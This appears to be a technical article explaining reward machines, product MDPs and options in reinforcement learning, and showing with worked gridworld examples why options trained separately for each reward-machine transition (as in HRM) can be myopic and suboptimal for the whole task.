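# Myopic suboptimality when reinforcement learning policies are trained separately for each reward-machine subtask

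## Reward machines, the product MDP and options

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its tasks have stages, such as fetching coffee and then carrying it to an office. A reward machine (RM) is a finite-state machine that specifies the reward for such a task. Its states record the agent's progress, and high-level events, such as reaching a coffee station, move the machine from one state to the next. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They reasoned that a programmer has to write the reward function anyway, so there is little point in hiding its structure from the learner.

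That structure can be used to train a separate policy for each transition of the machine. Each policy learns to finish its own stage quickly, which can leave the agent badly placed for the next one. For example, a policy trained to fetch coffee will head for the nearest coffee station, even if a slightly longer walk to another station would leave the agent next door to the office. Such policies are myopic, and following them in sequence can do worse than the best behaviour for the whole task. Defining this loss exactly requires the standard model of an environment.

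### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives the reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that p and r do not depend on anything that happened before the current state. The discount factor γ ∈ (0, 1] makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

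A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₙ is the reward on step n. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on step 4 adds 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return.

The Q-function of a policy, q(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After every step it shifts the entry for the pair just tried by a fraction α, the learning rate, toward a new target:

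q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

If s′ ends the episode, the target is the reward alone. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. It is called an "off-policy" method because the experience can come from any policy, including a partly random one that explores.

### Why the agent's position is not enough

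The usual example in work on reward machines is the office gridworld. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the grid has 12 columns and 9 rows, so the environment state is one of 108 positions. The agent moves up, down, left or right. A move always succeeds unless a wall blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. The original map has two coffee stations, a mail room, an office, four marked spots (A, B, C and D) and six decorations, which break if the agent steps on them.

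In the example task "bring coffee to the office without breaking a decoration", the agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else. The episode ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration.

In an example episode from Parac and colleagues, the agent starts at (4, 6) and steps left to (3, 6), where there is a coffee station. It steps back to (4, 6), then down to (4, 5) and (4, 4), which is the office. The last move earns the reward of 1. If the agent had walked straight down from its starting point, it would have made the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but earned nothing because it had no coffee. A function r(s, a, s′) can return only one number for that move, so no such function describes the task, and the reward is non-Markovian over S.

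The same gap affects the policy. The agent passes through (4, 6) twice and should go left the first time and down the second, but a policy that sees only the position has to treat both visits alike.

A programmer could fix this task by hand by adding a "has coffee" bit to the state, but every new task would then require changing the environment again. A reward machine stores the memory in a separate object and leaves the environment unchanged.

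### The reward machine and the labelling function

A reward machine works with a set P of propositions, each of which stands for an event that the agent can detect. In the office gridworld these are coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define an RM as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the initial state, a member of U.
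- F is a finite set of terminal states, none of which belongs to U.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the state-transition function. Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, and each subset lists the events that are true at one moment.
- δᵣ : U → [S × A × S → ℝ] is the state-reward function.

At each step the machine receives the set σ of events that are true, moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ), and outputs δᵣ(u), a reward function over environment steps. It stops when it reaches a terminal state. If F is empty, it never stops, which suits tasks without an end.

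In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ returns a number that depends only on the current RM state and the events. All the office tasks fit this form. The general form is needed when the reward also depends on details that no event records, such as the force a robot applies to its joints.

The labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2^P, links the environment to the machine. It maps each environment step to the set of events that are true after it. In the office, these are the events marked on the cell the agent has just entered, so L((4, 6), left, (3, 6)) = {coffee}. If the cell is unmarked, L returns the empty set.

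*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) criticises RMs for being unable to represent even Markovian tasks without a suitable labelling function L, because some event has to identify each state that gives a reward. This is true of simple reward machines but not of the general form, in which a machine with one state can output any Markovian reward function directly. Even the general form, however, needs events to move between states. Most work also assumes that L makes no mistakes. Parac and colleagues object that real sensors and classifiers do make them, and they design their method for noisy labels.

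Definitions vary somewhat between papers. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues let L depend only on the state reached, had no separate set of terminal states, and attached rewards to pairs of RM states. *RM-VLM* (2026) and Parac and colleagues both use one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failure. The coffee task is the same under all these definitions.

### The coffee task, step by step

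The machine for the coffee task has two non-terminal states. In u₀ the agent has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has coffee. Two terminal states, here named "delivered" and "broken", end the episode.

| RM state | Events after the step | Next RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | delivered | 1 |
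| u₁ | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The conditions that lead out of one state must be mutually exclusive, or the next state would be ambiguous. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) takes care to meet this requirement. Its version includes a direct edge from u₀ to success for a cell that holds both the coffee and the office, although the office map has no such cell.

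Fed with the four-step episode, the machine runs as follows.

| Step | Move | Cell entered | Events | RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | u₁ → delivered | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.729. If the agent walks straight down instead, it enters the office while the machine is still in u₀. The event "office" has no effect in that state, so the reward is 0 and the episode continues.

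This machine gives the agent no direct penalty for breaking a decoration, but the episode ends, so the agent can no longer earn the reward of 1. Designers can also add a direct penalty. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, gives a reward of minus infinity for stepping on a decoration.

Other tasks need machines of other shapes. To deliver both coffee and mail, the agent may collect them in either order, so the machine branches at u₀, with one edge for coffee and another for mail, and the branches meet again once the agent has both. A reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a regular expression can describe, so it can't keep an unbounded count of how often the agent has visited a state. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, by Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, adds a stack to get past this limit. Their example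 is an agent that must find a treasure in a maze and retrace its route to the start.

### The product MDP

In the four-step episode the agent stands at (4, 6) twice, once with the machine in u₀ and once with it in u₁. The RM state supplies exactly the part of the history that the position lacks. This suggests treating the pair (s, u) as the state, and Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment with a reward machine attached is an ordinary MDP over such pairs. This product MDP has the state set S × (U ∪ F) and keeps the actions and the discount factor of the environment. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) under action a is

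- p(s′ | s, a), if u is in U and u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′));
- p(s′ | s, a), if u is in F and u′ = u;
- 0 otherwise.

The environment is the only source of randomness. Once it has produced s′, the labelling function determines the events, and these determine u′. A machine that has reached a terminal state stays in it. The reward for the step is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′), or δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) for a simple machine, and 0 if u is already terminal.

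Every quantity in these rules depends only on s, u, a and s′, so the product MDP is Markovian. Moving down from (4, 5), which caused the earlier problem, gives a reward of 1 when the RM state is u₁ and 0 when it is u₀. A single reward function can now assign both rewards because ((4, 5), u₁) and ((4, 5), u₀) are different states. A policy takes the form π(a | s, u), and any such policy has the same expected discounted return in the product MDP as in the original task.

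The coffee task has 108 × 2 = 216 pairs in which the task is unfinished. A policy could instead condition on the full sequence of past events, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues point out that the space of such sequences becomes very large for long histories. However, the product is small only if the machine is small. Programmers can compile a machine from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. According to Alechina and Logan, the machine can in the worst case be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

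Alechina and Logan note that the agent in the product MDP observes the current RM state but cannot "look ahead" in the machine. It has to pick up the mail by chance to learn that doing so completes a step.

### Options and the high-level policy

Since the product is an ordinary MDP, any standard method can learn the task whole, as one policy over pairs. The alternative is to divide the behaviour into longer units and learn to choose among those. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied the usual formal tool, the option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

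- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the inner policy, chooses the actions while the option runs.
- β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

Once an option has started in a state in I, its inner policy picks an action and the environment moves to a new state. The option then ends with the probability that β assigns to that state; otherwise the inner policy picks another action. Sutton and colleagues give an option for opening a door as an example. Its inner policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, its ending rule stops the option once the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

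For tasks with a reward machine, the states in this definition are the pairs of the product MDP. An option for fetching coffee could start at any position while the RM state is u₀ and end as soon as the machine leaves u₀. Defining options this way gives one option for each transition of a machine.

A high-level policy chooses among options just as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. It picks an option, waits until that option ends some k steps later, and picks again in the resulting state. It therefore faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions can last for different lengths of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with any fixed set of options gives rise to one. This holds because the start state and the option together determine the expected reward along the way and the joint distribution of the end state and the duration.

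Discounting has to respect the duration. If an option runs for k steps, its own rewards add up to R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)rₖ, and whatever follows counts γ^k times its value. Q-learning carries over with this one change. When option o, started in s, ends in s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [ R + γ^k · max over o′ of Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The four-step coffee episode provides a check. The option for fetching coffee takes one step and earns 0. An option for delivering it takes three steps and earns 1 on the third, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81 when the option starts. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, the same return as before.

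Options are attractive because they spread information about distant rewards in fewer updates. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid of four rooms, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. They placed the goal in a hallway and computed state values by repeated sweeps over the grid. With single moves, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had their initial value of zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value by then.

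However, the high-level policy cannot control what happens between its decisions. The update above uses only an option's total reward, its duration and the state in which it ended. In the coffee task, the high-level policy can choose to fetch coffee, but the inner policy determines which of the two stations the agent visits and therefore where the walk to the office begins.

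## Learning one option for each reward-machine transition

In a 2020 preprint and its 2022 journal version, Toro Icarte and colleagues build options directly from the machine, in a method called hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM). The agent learns one option for each transition and, at the same time, a high-level policy that chooses among the options. Each pass through the main loop covers one step in the environment:

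1. If no option is running, the high-level policy picks one that starts in the current RM state.
2. The option's inner policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state.
3. The labelling function returns the events, and the machine outputs a reward and moves to its next state.
4. HRM updates the inner policies of all the options.
5. If the RM state has changed or the episode is over, the option ends and HRM updates the high-level policy.

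The agent explores at both levels. In the gridworld experiments, it chooses randomly with probability 0.1 and otherwise makes the choice with the highest estimated value.

### The options of the coffee-and-mail machine

In the coffee task, the agent has only one sensible order of stages, so the high-level policy has little to decide. When the task is to bring both coffee and mail to the office, the agent can collect them in either order. The reward machine for this task has four non-terminal states and one terminal state, here named "done".

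| RM state | The agent has | Event | Next RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | nothing | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | nothing | mail | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | coffee | mail | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂ | mail | coffee | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ | both | office | done | 1 |

After any other event the machine stays in its state and outputs 0.

HRM defines an option ⟨u, uₜ⟩ whenever some set of events takes the machine from u to uₜ in one step. This includes staying in the same state (uₜ = u). State u₀ therefore has three options (stay, get coffee, get mail), u₁, u₂ and u₃ have two each, and the terminal state has none, which makes nine in all.

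The option for the pair ⟨u, uₜ⟩ can start at any position when the machine is in u. It ends exactly when the machine leaves u or the environment reaches a terminal state. The RM state stays the same while the option runs, so the inner policy π(a | s) needs only the environment state as input.

An option also ends when the machine leaves u for a state other than the option's target. Suppose the agent is carrying nothing, chooses ⟨u₀, u₂⟩ to get the mail first, and steps on a coffee station along the way. The machine moves to u₁, the option ends without success, and the high-level policy chooses again, with the agent now carrying coffee.

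In practice, Toro Icarte and colleagues don't train the self-loop options, those with uₜ = u, because no optimal high-level policy in their domains needs one. Waiting in the coffee-and-mail task earns no reward and delays the final one. A self-loop option would be useful if the machine rewarded the agent for staying in a state, as in a task that rewards a robot for every step it stands guard. Without the self-loops, five of the nine options remain.

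They also drop options that lead to "bad" terminal states. The version of the coffee-and-mail task in their experiments forbids breaking decorations. If each of the four non-terminal states has an edge to a "broken" ending, the definition gives thirteen options, four of which would train the agent to break decorations. To remove these, the designer has to know in advance which endings are worthless.

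### The local training reward

Each inner policy learns from its own local reward. *rm_environment.py*, a file in the code that Toro Icarte and colleagues released, computes it by starting from the reward that the machine would output in state u and adding a second term:

r(u, uₜ)(s, a, s′) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + b

- b = r⁺ if the step moves the machine from u to uₜ, and uₜ ≠ u.
- b = r⁻ if the option ends in any other way, either because the machine moves to a different state or because the environment ends the episode.
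- b = 0 if the option continues.

The designer chooses r⁺, the completion bonus, and r⁻, which is meant as a penalty for failure. In the gridworlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ to 1 and r⁻ to 0, so an option that fails misses the bonus but receives no penalty.

When the RM state changes, the code adds r⁺ or r⁻ to the machine's reward, whereas a printed version of the formula replaces that reward with r⁺ or r⁻. In the coffee-and-mail task this affects only the last option, ⟨u₃, done⟩, which receives 1 + 1 = 2 for reaching the office under the code and 1 under the printed formula. The best policy is the shortest route to the office in both cases. The difference could matter for a robot that is penalized for applying force, because the printed formula omits the penalty on the final step.

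If the machine outputs 0 until an option succeeds on its k-th step, the option's return from the completion bonus is γ^(k−1) · r⁺. With γ = 0.9 and r⁺ = 1, success on the third step is worth 0.81 and on the eighth about 0.48. The inner policy therefore learns to trigger its transition as fast as it can. The local reward contains no term for what the agent can do afterwards, so HRM can settle on a policy that is suboptimal for the whole task.

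### Updating every option from each step

The agent follows one option at a time, but HRM learns about all of them from every step. This works because the environment's response does not depend on the RM state. A step to the left takes the agent to the same cell whether or not it is carrying coffee. HRM can therefore use the observed step (s, a, s′) and its events σ to compute what the machine would have done in any other state ū.

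For each option ⟨ū, ūₜ⟩, HRM computes the local reward r for the step and applies a Q-learning update to that option's own table, q. The target is r if the option would have ended on this step, and r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′) if it would have continued.

For example, an agent at (4, 6) with neither coffee nor mail might step left onto the coffee station at (3, 6). It can use this one step to train all five options.

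| Option | Purpose | Machine's response to "coffee" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨u₀, u₁⟩ | get coffee first | u₀ → u₁, success | 1 |
| ⟨u₀, u₂⟩ | get mail first | u₀ → u₁, failure | 0 |
| ⟨u₁, u₃⟩ | get mail, already holding coffee | stays in u₁ | 0.9 · max q at (3, 6) |
| ⟨u₂, u₃⟩ | get coffee, already holding mail | u₂ → u₃, success | 1 |
| ⟨u₃, done⟩ | go to the office | stays in u₃ | 0.9 · max q at (3, 6) |

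The option ⟨u₂, u₃⟩ has just learned where to find coffee, even though the agent has not held the mail in this episode. The option ⟨u₀, u₂⟩ has learned to walk around the coffee station on the way to the mail room.

The published pseudocode has an error in the test for whether an option has ended. Under the ending rule, line 15 should compare δᵤ(ū, σ) with ū, the RM state in which the option starts, but the printed line compares it with u, the RM state the agent is in. In the example, the agent is in u₀ and the option ⟨u₁, u₃⟩ would have stayed in u₁. Because u₁ differs from u₀, the printed test treats this option as finished and sets its target to 0. The agent's experience in u₀ could then not improve the option's estimate of how far away the mail room is.

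The slip also causes the opposite error. Suppose the agent already holds coffee, so the machine is in u₁, and the agent steps on a coffee station again. For ⟨u₀, u₁⟩, this step is a success and should be final. But the option's new RM state, u₁, equals the agent's, so the printed test lets the option continue and adds a future value to the bonus. The code in *rm_environment.py* compares the new state with the option's own start state, as the ending rule requires, so the mistake is probably only in the paper.

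The code also skips some updates that the pseudocode would make. Once the agent has stepped on a coffee station, the machine cannot be in u₀ or u₂, because the event would have moved it out of either state. So on the next step, the code updates only the options that start in u₁ or u₃.

### What the high-level policy decides and how it learns

The high-level policy can choose only among options that start in the current RM state. After pruning, its only decision in the coffee-and-mail machine is whether to get the coffee or the mail first, because u₁, u₂ and u₃ each have only one option left.

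Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that the choice in u₀ can depend on whether the coffee or the mail is closer to the agent. The high-level policy can learn a better rule than going to the nearer one, because its reward comes from the reward machine and not from the completion bonuses. Suppose the agent is 3 steps from the only coffee station and 5 from the mail room, and the coffee station and mail room are 6 steps apart. The office is 1 step from the coffee station and 5 from the mail room. Getting the coffee first takes 3 + 6 + 5 = 14 steps, for a return of 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.254. Getting the mail first takes 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 steps, for a return of 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314. A fully trained high-level policy therefore gets the mail first, although the coffee is nearer.

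It learns this from the usual multi-step update for options, applied to pairs (s, u). The target is R, the machine's discounted reward while the option ran, plus γ^k times the value of the best option that can start in the new RM state. If the episode is over, the target is R alone. In the example, the option for getting the mail first runs for 5 steps and earns R = 0. The agent then needs 7 more steps, so the value at the mail room is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 and the target is 0.9⁵ · 0.531 ≈ 0.314, the same return as before.

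The pseudocode replaces s with s′ after every step, so when the option ends, s is the last state before the transition. Implemented as written, the update would credit that state with the return from the whole option. An implementation has to store the state in which the option started and update that state's entry instead.

The high-level policy gets one update each time an option ends, while the inner policies get updates on every step. Early in training, its value estimates also depend on options that are still poor. If the agent wanders for forty steps under the mail option before it finds the mail room, getting the mail first will look bad until the option improves and the agent tries it again. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), which lets one machine call another, notes that learning the upper and lower levels at once can be unstable for this reason.

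### The 2018 baselines: one option per event

Toro Icarte and colleagues had used options with reward machines before HRM. In 2018, they compared their own method with two hierarchical baselines that train one option for each event, a design they took from a 2016 method by Kulkarni and colleagues. An option for coffee ends when the event "coffee" becomes true, and its inner policy learns to make that happen as soon as possible. As in HRM, all the options learn in parallel from the same experience.

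The first baseline, HRL, lets the high-level policy choose any of these options at any time, so it has to learn by trial and error that going to the office is useless while the agent has nothing to deliver. The second, HRL-RM, uses the reward machine to remove options that do not lead to reward. For example, if the task is to patrol A, B, C and D in order, the only option left at the start is the one that goes to A.

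| Method | Options for coffee and mail | Choices in u₀ | An option ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRL | 8, one for each event in the office | all 8 | its event occurs |
| HRL-RM | 3: coffee, mail, office | coffee or mail | its event occurs |
| HRM, after pruning | 5, one for each transition | coffee first or mail first | the RM state changes |

The per-event baselines use the same mail option in u₀ and u₁, while HRM trains a separate one for each. Under HRM's local reward, stepping on a coffee station in u₀ ends the mail option without a bonus, so the option learns to avoid coffee stations. In u₁ the agent already has coffee, so stepping on one is harmless. If the baselines' shared option crosses a coffee station in u₀, it continues until it reaches the mail room, and the machine moves from u₀ through u₁ to u₃ during a single option.

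Constraints also take more manual work in the baselines. An option trained only to trigger its own event has no incentive to avoid decorations, so Toro Icarte and colleagues built the avoidance into the options for their experiments. HRM options learn this avoidance from the reward machine, because breaking a decoration moves the machine to a terminal state and the option loses its bonus.

HRM needs more policies to achieve this precision. The four office tasks are delivering coffee, delivering mail, patrolling the four marked spots, and delivering both coffee and mail. After pruning, their machines have 2 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 13 transitions, while seven per-event options cover all four tasks.

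### Why designers split tasks this way

The main advantage is that the agent can earn reward at every stage. An agent that learns the coffee-and-mail task as a whole sees no reward until it has collected both items and reached the office within one episode, which may take a long time to happen by chance. An option gets its bonus as soon as the agent triggers that option's transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a simulated running robot must pass four points and reach a fifth. The reward machine gives a reward of 1,000 at the fifth point and otherwise outputs only small penalties for applying force. HRM gives the robot's options a bonus at each of the five points.

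Each policy is also simpler, since it handles one stage and can ignore the RM state, but this doesn't necessarily save memory. With 108 positions and 4 actions, each option in the office needs a table of 432 entries, so five options need 2,160, while a single policy over the product MDP needs 4 × 432 = 1,728. Separate policies help because reward information only has to propagate from the end of a stage back to its beginning, instead of through the whole task. When the options use a neural network instead of tables, *rm_environment.py* supplies the environment state together with a code for the option, so one network can learn all the inner policies.

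Finally, designers hope to reuse what the agent has learned. HRM reuses experience, so a step taken during the patrol task also updates the options of the delivery tasks. Its policies stay separate, because the code creates a new option for each transition of each machine, even when two tasks both begin with fetching coffee. With per-event options, one coffee policy can serve every task that involves coffee. *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines* (2022) uses named behaviours that the agent can reuse within and across tasks. If the agent already knows how to solve the subtasks, this helps it handle a new combination of them without further training. Policies are easiest to reuse when their training does not depend on the next stage, because that stage differs from task to task.

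## Why a separately trained option ignores what comes next

An option trained without regard to the next stage earns the same completion bonus in every exit state. An exit state is the environment state the agent is in when the reward machine transition occurs. Some exit states are much better starting points for the next stage than others.

### The local and the global objective

Suppose that an option always succeeds, and that it ends at step T in exit state s_T, with the reward machine moving to u′. Suppose also that the machine outputs 0 until then and a reward r on the last step. Two objectives are possible for the option's inner policy:

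- Local: E[ γ^(T−1) · r⁺ ]
- Global: E[ γ^(T−1) · (r + γ · V*(s_T, u′)) ]

E stands for the expected value, and V*(s_T, u′) is the continuation value, the best expected discounted return from the exit state and the new RM state onward. HRM trains the inner policy on the local objective. To get the best result for the whole task, the inner policy would have to maximise the global one. (HRM's code also adds r to the local bonus, but r is 0 when the agent fetches coffee.)

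Both objectives shrink by a factor of γ with every step, so both favour speed. However, the bonus r⁺ is a constant that the designer picks, while the continuation value depends on where the option ends. If every exit state had the same continuation value, the two objectives would rank all inner policies alike. This is always true of the last stage of a task with a fixed final reward, because nothing follows it and V* is 0. In the coffee task, the option that walks to the office therefore has the right objective, and only the option that fetches the coffee can learn a policy that is suboptimal for the whole task.

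When a step fires an option's transition, HRM sets the target for that step to r + r⁺, with no term for future reward. For the same step, Q-learning over the product MDP uses r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′), where the second term is its current estimate of the continuation value. HRM's high-level update contains a similar term, but that update changes only the estimated value of choosing the option and does not affect the actions inside it.

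Toro Icarte and colleagues give the same explanation, and call the approach "myopic" because its options take the quickest route to their transitions regardless of how this affects later performance. They had already warned in 2018 that their per-event options had this weakness. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the work on reward machines, applies the word "myopic" to any method that splits an instruction into subtasks and solves each one without considering those that follow.

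### Two coffee stations

Suppose a building has two coffee stations, A and B. Station A is 3 steps from the agent's starting point and 12 from the office. Station B is 5 steps from the start and 5 from the office. The agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, with γ = 0.9 and r⁺ = 1.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from start to coffee | 3 | 5 |
| Steps from coffee to office | 12 | 5 |
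| Local objective | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Continuation value | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.229 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 |

The option goes to A because 0.81 is more than 0.656. The agent then needs 15 steps for a task it could finish in 10, and its return is 41% lower than the best possible.

Q-learning over the product MDP correctly accounts for what follows each station. Its target for the final step is 0.9 · 0.314 ≈ 0.282 at station A and 0.9 · 0.656 ≈ 0.590 at station B. Discounted back to the start, these become 0.229 and 0.387. HRM's target is 1 at both stations, so only the length of the walk can make their values at the start differ.

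Whether the option chooses the wrong station depends on where the agent starts. Going to B saves 7 steps on the way to the office, so B is the better choice whenever it is less than 7 steps farther away than A. The option chooses A whenever A is closer, so it is wrong whenever B is 1 to 6 steps farther away. It is right when B is the closer station.

*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (Xu and Fekri, 2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent must collect wood, then a diamond, then an axe, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. Wood is in two places, and separately trained options may take the nearer wood even though the other gives a better route overall. If the episode is limited to 12 steps, an agent that takes the nearer wood cannot finish the task. With the same limit in the coffee example, the return from A would fall to 0 and the return from B would not change.

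Xu and Fekri attribute the suboptimality to "lossy symbolic observation", meaning that one symbol, such as "wood", can stand for several environment states. In HRM the inner policy observes the agent's exact position, but the bonus depends only on the symbol, so the information is lost there. A designer could define separate events for coffee from A and coffee from B, and give the machine a separate state for each. HRM would then train one option per station, and the high-level policy would learn that they are worth 0.229 and 0.387. But the designer would have to know in advance which differences between exit states matter.

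*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer. If the robot considers only the first step, it cannot tell which shelf to approach.

### Quick repairs on the same numbers

The table lists several simple changes to the training reward that might seem to help, and what each does to the local objective in the coffee example.

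| Training reward for the coffee option | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| r⁺ = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| r⁺ = 100, γ = 0.9 | 81 | 65.6 |
| r⁺ = 1, γ = 0.9, with shaping by RM state | 0.981 | 0.966 |
| r⁺ = 1, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r⁺ = 1, γ = 1, cost of 0.01 per step | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A larger completion bonus multiplies both scores by the same number, so the option still goes to A. Changing r⁻ has no effect either, because neither route fails. If the machine also gives a penalty for something else, such as the force a robot applies to its joints, a larger bonus makes that penalty relatively less important, and the option incurs more of it to finish faster.

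In a proof in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) compare the quickest policy for a subtask with a slower one that belongs to the best solution of the whole task. They observe that the agent will prefer the quicker policy under any constant final reward. By their inequality, the agent in the coffee example would choose the slower policy only if the bonus at A were less than 0.81 times the bonus at B. Reversing the choice therefore depends on the ratio between the bonuses at different exits, which a single r⁺ fixes at 1.

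Reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress, fails for a similar reason if its values depend only on the RM state. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a version that computes a value Φ(u) for each RM state from the machine alone and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward at each step. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, Φ(u₀) = −0.9 and Φ(u₁) = −1. If the coffee option trains on the shaped reward, reaching coffee in k steps scores 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.9^(k−1). The gap between the stations shrinks to a tenth, but A still scores higher because Φ(u₁) is the same whether the agent is holding coffee at A or at B, so the shaping doesn't offset A's advantage.

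Setting γ to 1 removes the incentive to finish quickly. The local objective is then 1 for reaching either station, even if the policy wanders for a thousand steps before it finds coffee, so the option might go to B only by chance. If γ is also 1 for the whole task, the two routes tie globally too, because time no longer affects the return. A designer can encourage quick deliveries with a small penalty for each step, but then the option again prefers A even though B is better for the whole task. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the option scores 0.97 for going to A and 0.95 for going to B, while the whole task is worth 0.85 through A and 0.90 through B.

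### What the high-level policy can and cannot correct

The high-level policy does take the future into account, which is how it learned to get the mail before the coffee in the earlier example. Here it correctly learns that fetching coffee from the starting point is worth 0.9³ · 0.314 ≈ 0.229 with the option as it stands. But u₀ has only one useful option, so the policy has nothing better to choose. Restoring the self-loop option would not help, because it ends only when the machine leaves u₀. The high-level policy could not use it to move the agent closer to B and then switch to fetching coffee.

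When subtasks can be completed in several orders, the high-level policy can sometimes partly compensate for myopic options. It learns how each option turns out, including the poor exit states, and may choose an order in which those states matter less.

Another idea is to let the agent reconsider its choice of option at every step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an agent loses by committing to a subtask until it ends. In their example gridworld, where each step gives a reward of −1, an agent that commits has an expected return of −12. Choosing again at every step with the same high-level policy raises this to −11, and training the high-level policy to choose at every step raises it to −8. The subtask policies stay fixed in all three cases.

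This loss differs from the one in the coffee example, where choosing again at every step would select the same option each time and leave the return at 0.229. Choosing again could help if the agent had other options to switch to. For example, if the shortest way to the office ran past station B, an agent with an option for going to the office could start with that option and pick up the coffee on the way.

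Liu and Jing's framework shows that options do not have to be myopic. It gives each subtask a reward for every step and a separate exit reward. Liu and Jing note that an option's exit reward can be the value that the level above assigns to the state where the option ends. HRM uses the constant r⁺ instead.

### Why more training does not help

The failure here occurs even when the option's values are exact. An exact table for the coffee option contains 0.81 for the first step toward A and 0.656 for the first step toward B. These values are correct for the local objective, and further visits to either station would not change them. The failure therefore does not come from common problems in reinforcement learning such as too little exploration, too little training, or a neural network that estimates values badly. Toro Icarte and colleagues say that HRM can converge to a suboptimal solution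 "even in the tabular case".

More exploration can make the agent worse at the task. Suppose it has found only station B. Its option goes there, and the agent earns a return of 0.387. Once it discovers A and its estimates settle, the option switches to A and the return falls to 0.229.

Exact learning at the higher level doesn't remove the problem either. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves how fast Q-learning over options converges when the agent seeks the highest average reward per step in a task that never ends. The expected squared error in the option values falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k iterations, and the result covers options built from reward-machine transitions. However, the algorithm converges to the best policy that selects among the given options. If the agent started again from the same place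 after each delivery, it would earn a reward every 15 steps by way of A and every 10 steps by way of B. With only the option that goes to A, the algorithm would converge to the lower reward rate.

The option that goes to A is optimal for HRM's local reward, but the best policy for the whole task needs an option that is not. Saha and colleagues also say that the best overall policy requires options that are optimal for their subtasks, which is false if "optimal" refers to that local reward. Researchers call a solution like HRM's recursively optimal because each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward.

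Poor training and a poor objective can occur together, especially with neural networks. One way to tell them apart is to measure how well an option does on its own training reward. An option that scores badly needs better training, but if it already scores as well as possible and the whole task still goes badly, more training on the same reward will not help.

### Exit states that differ in speed or in what remains possible

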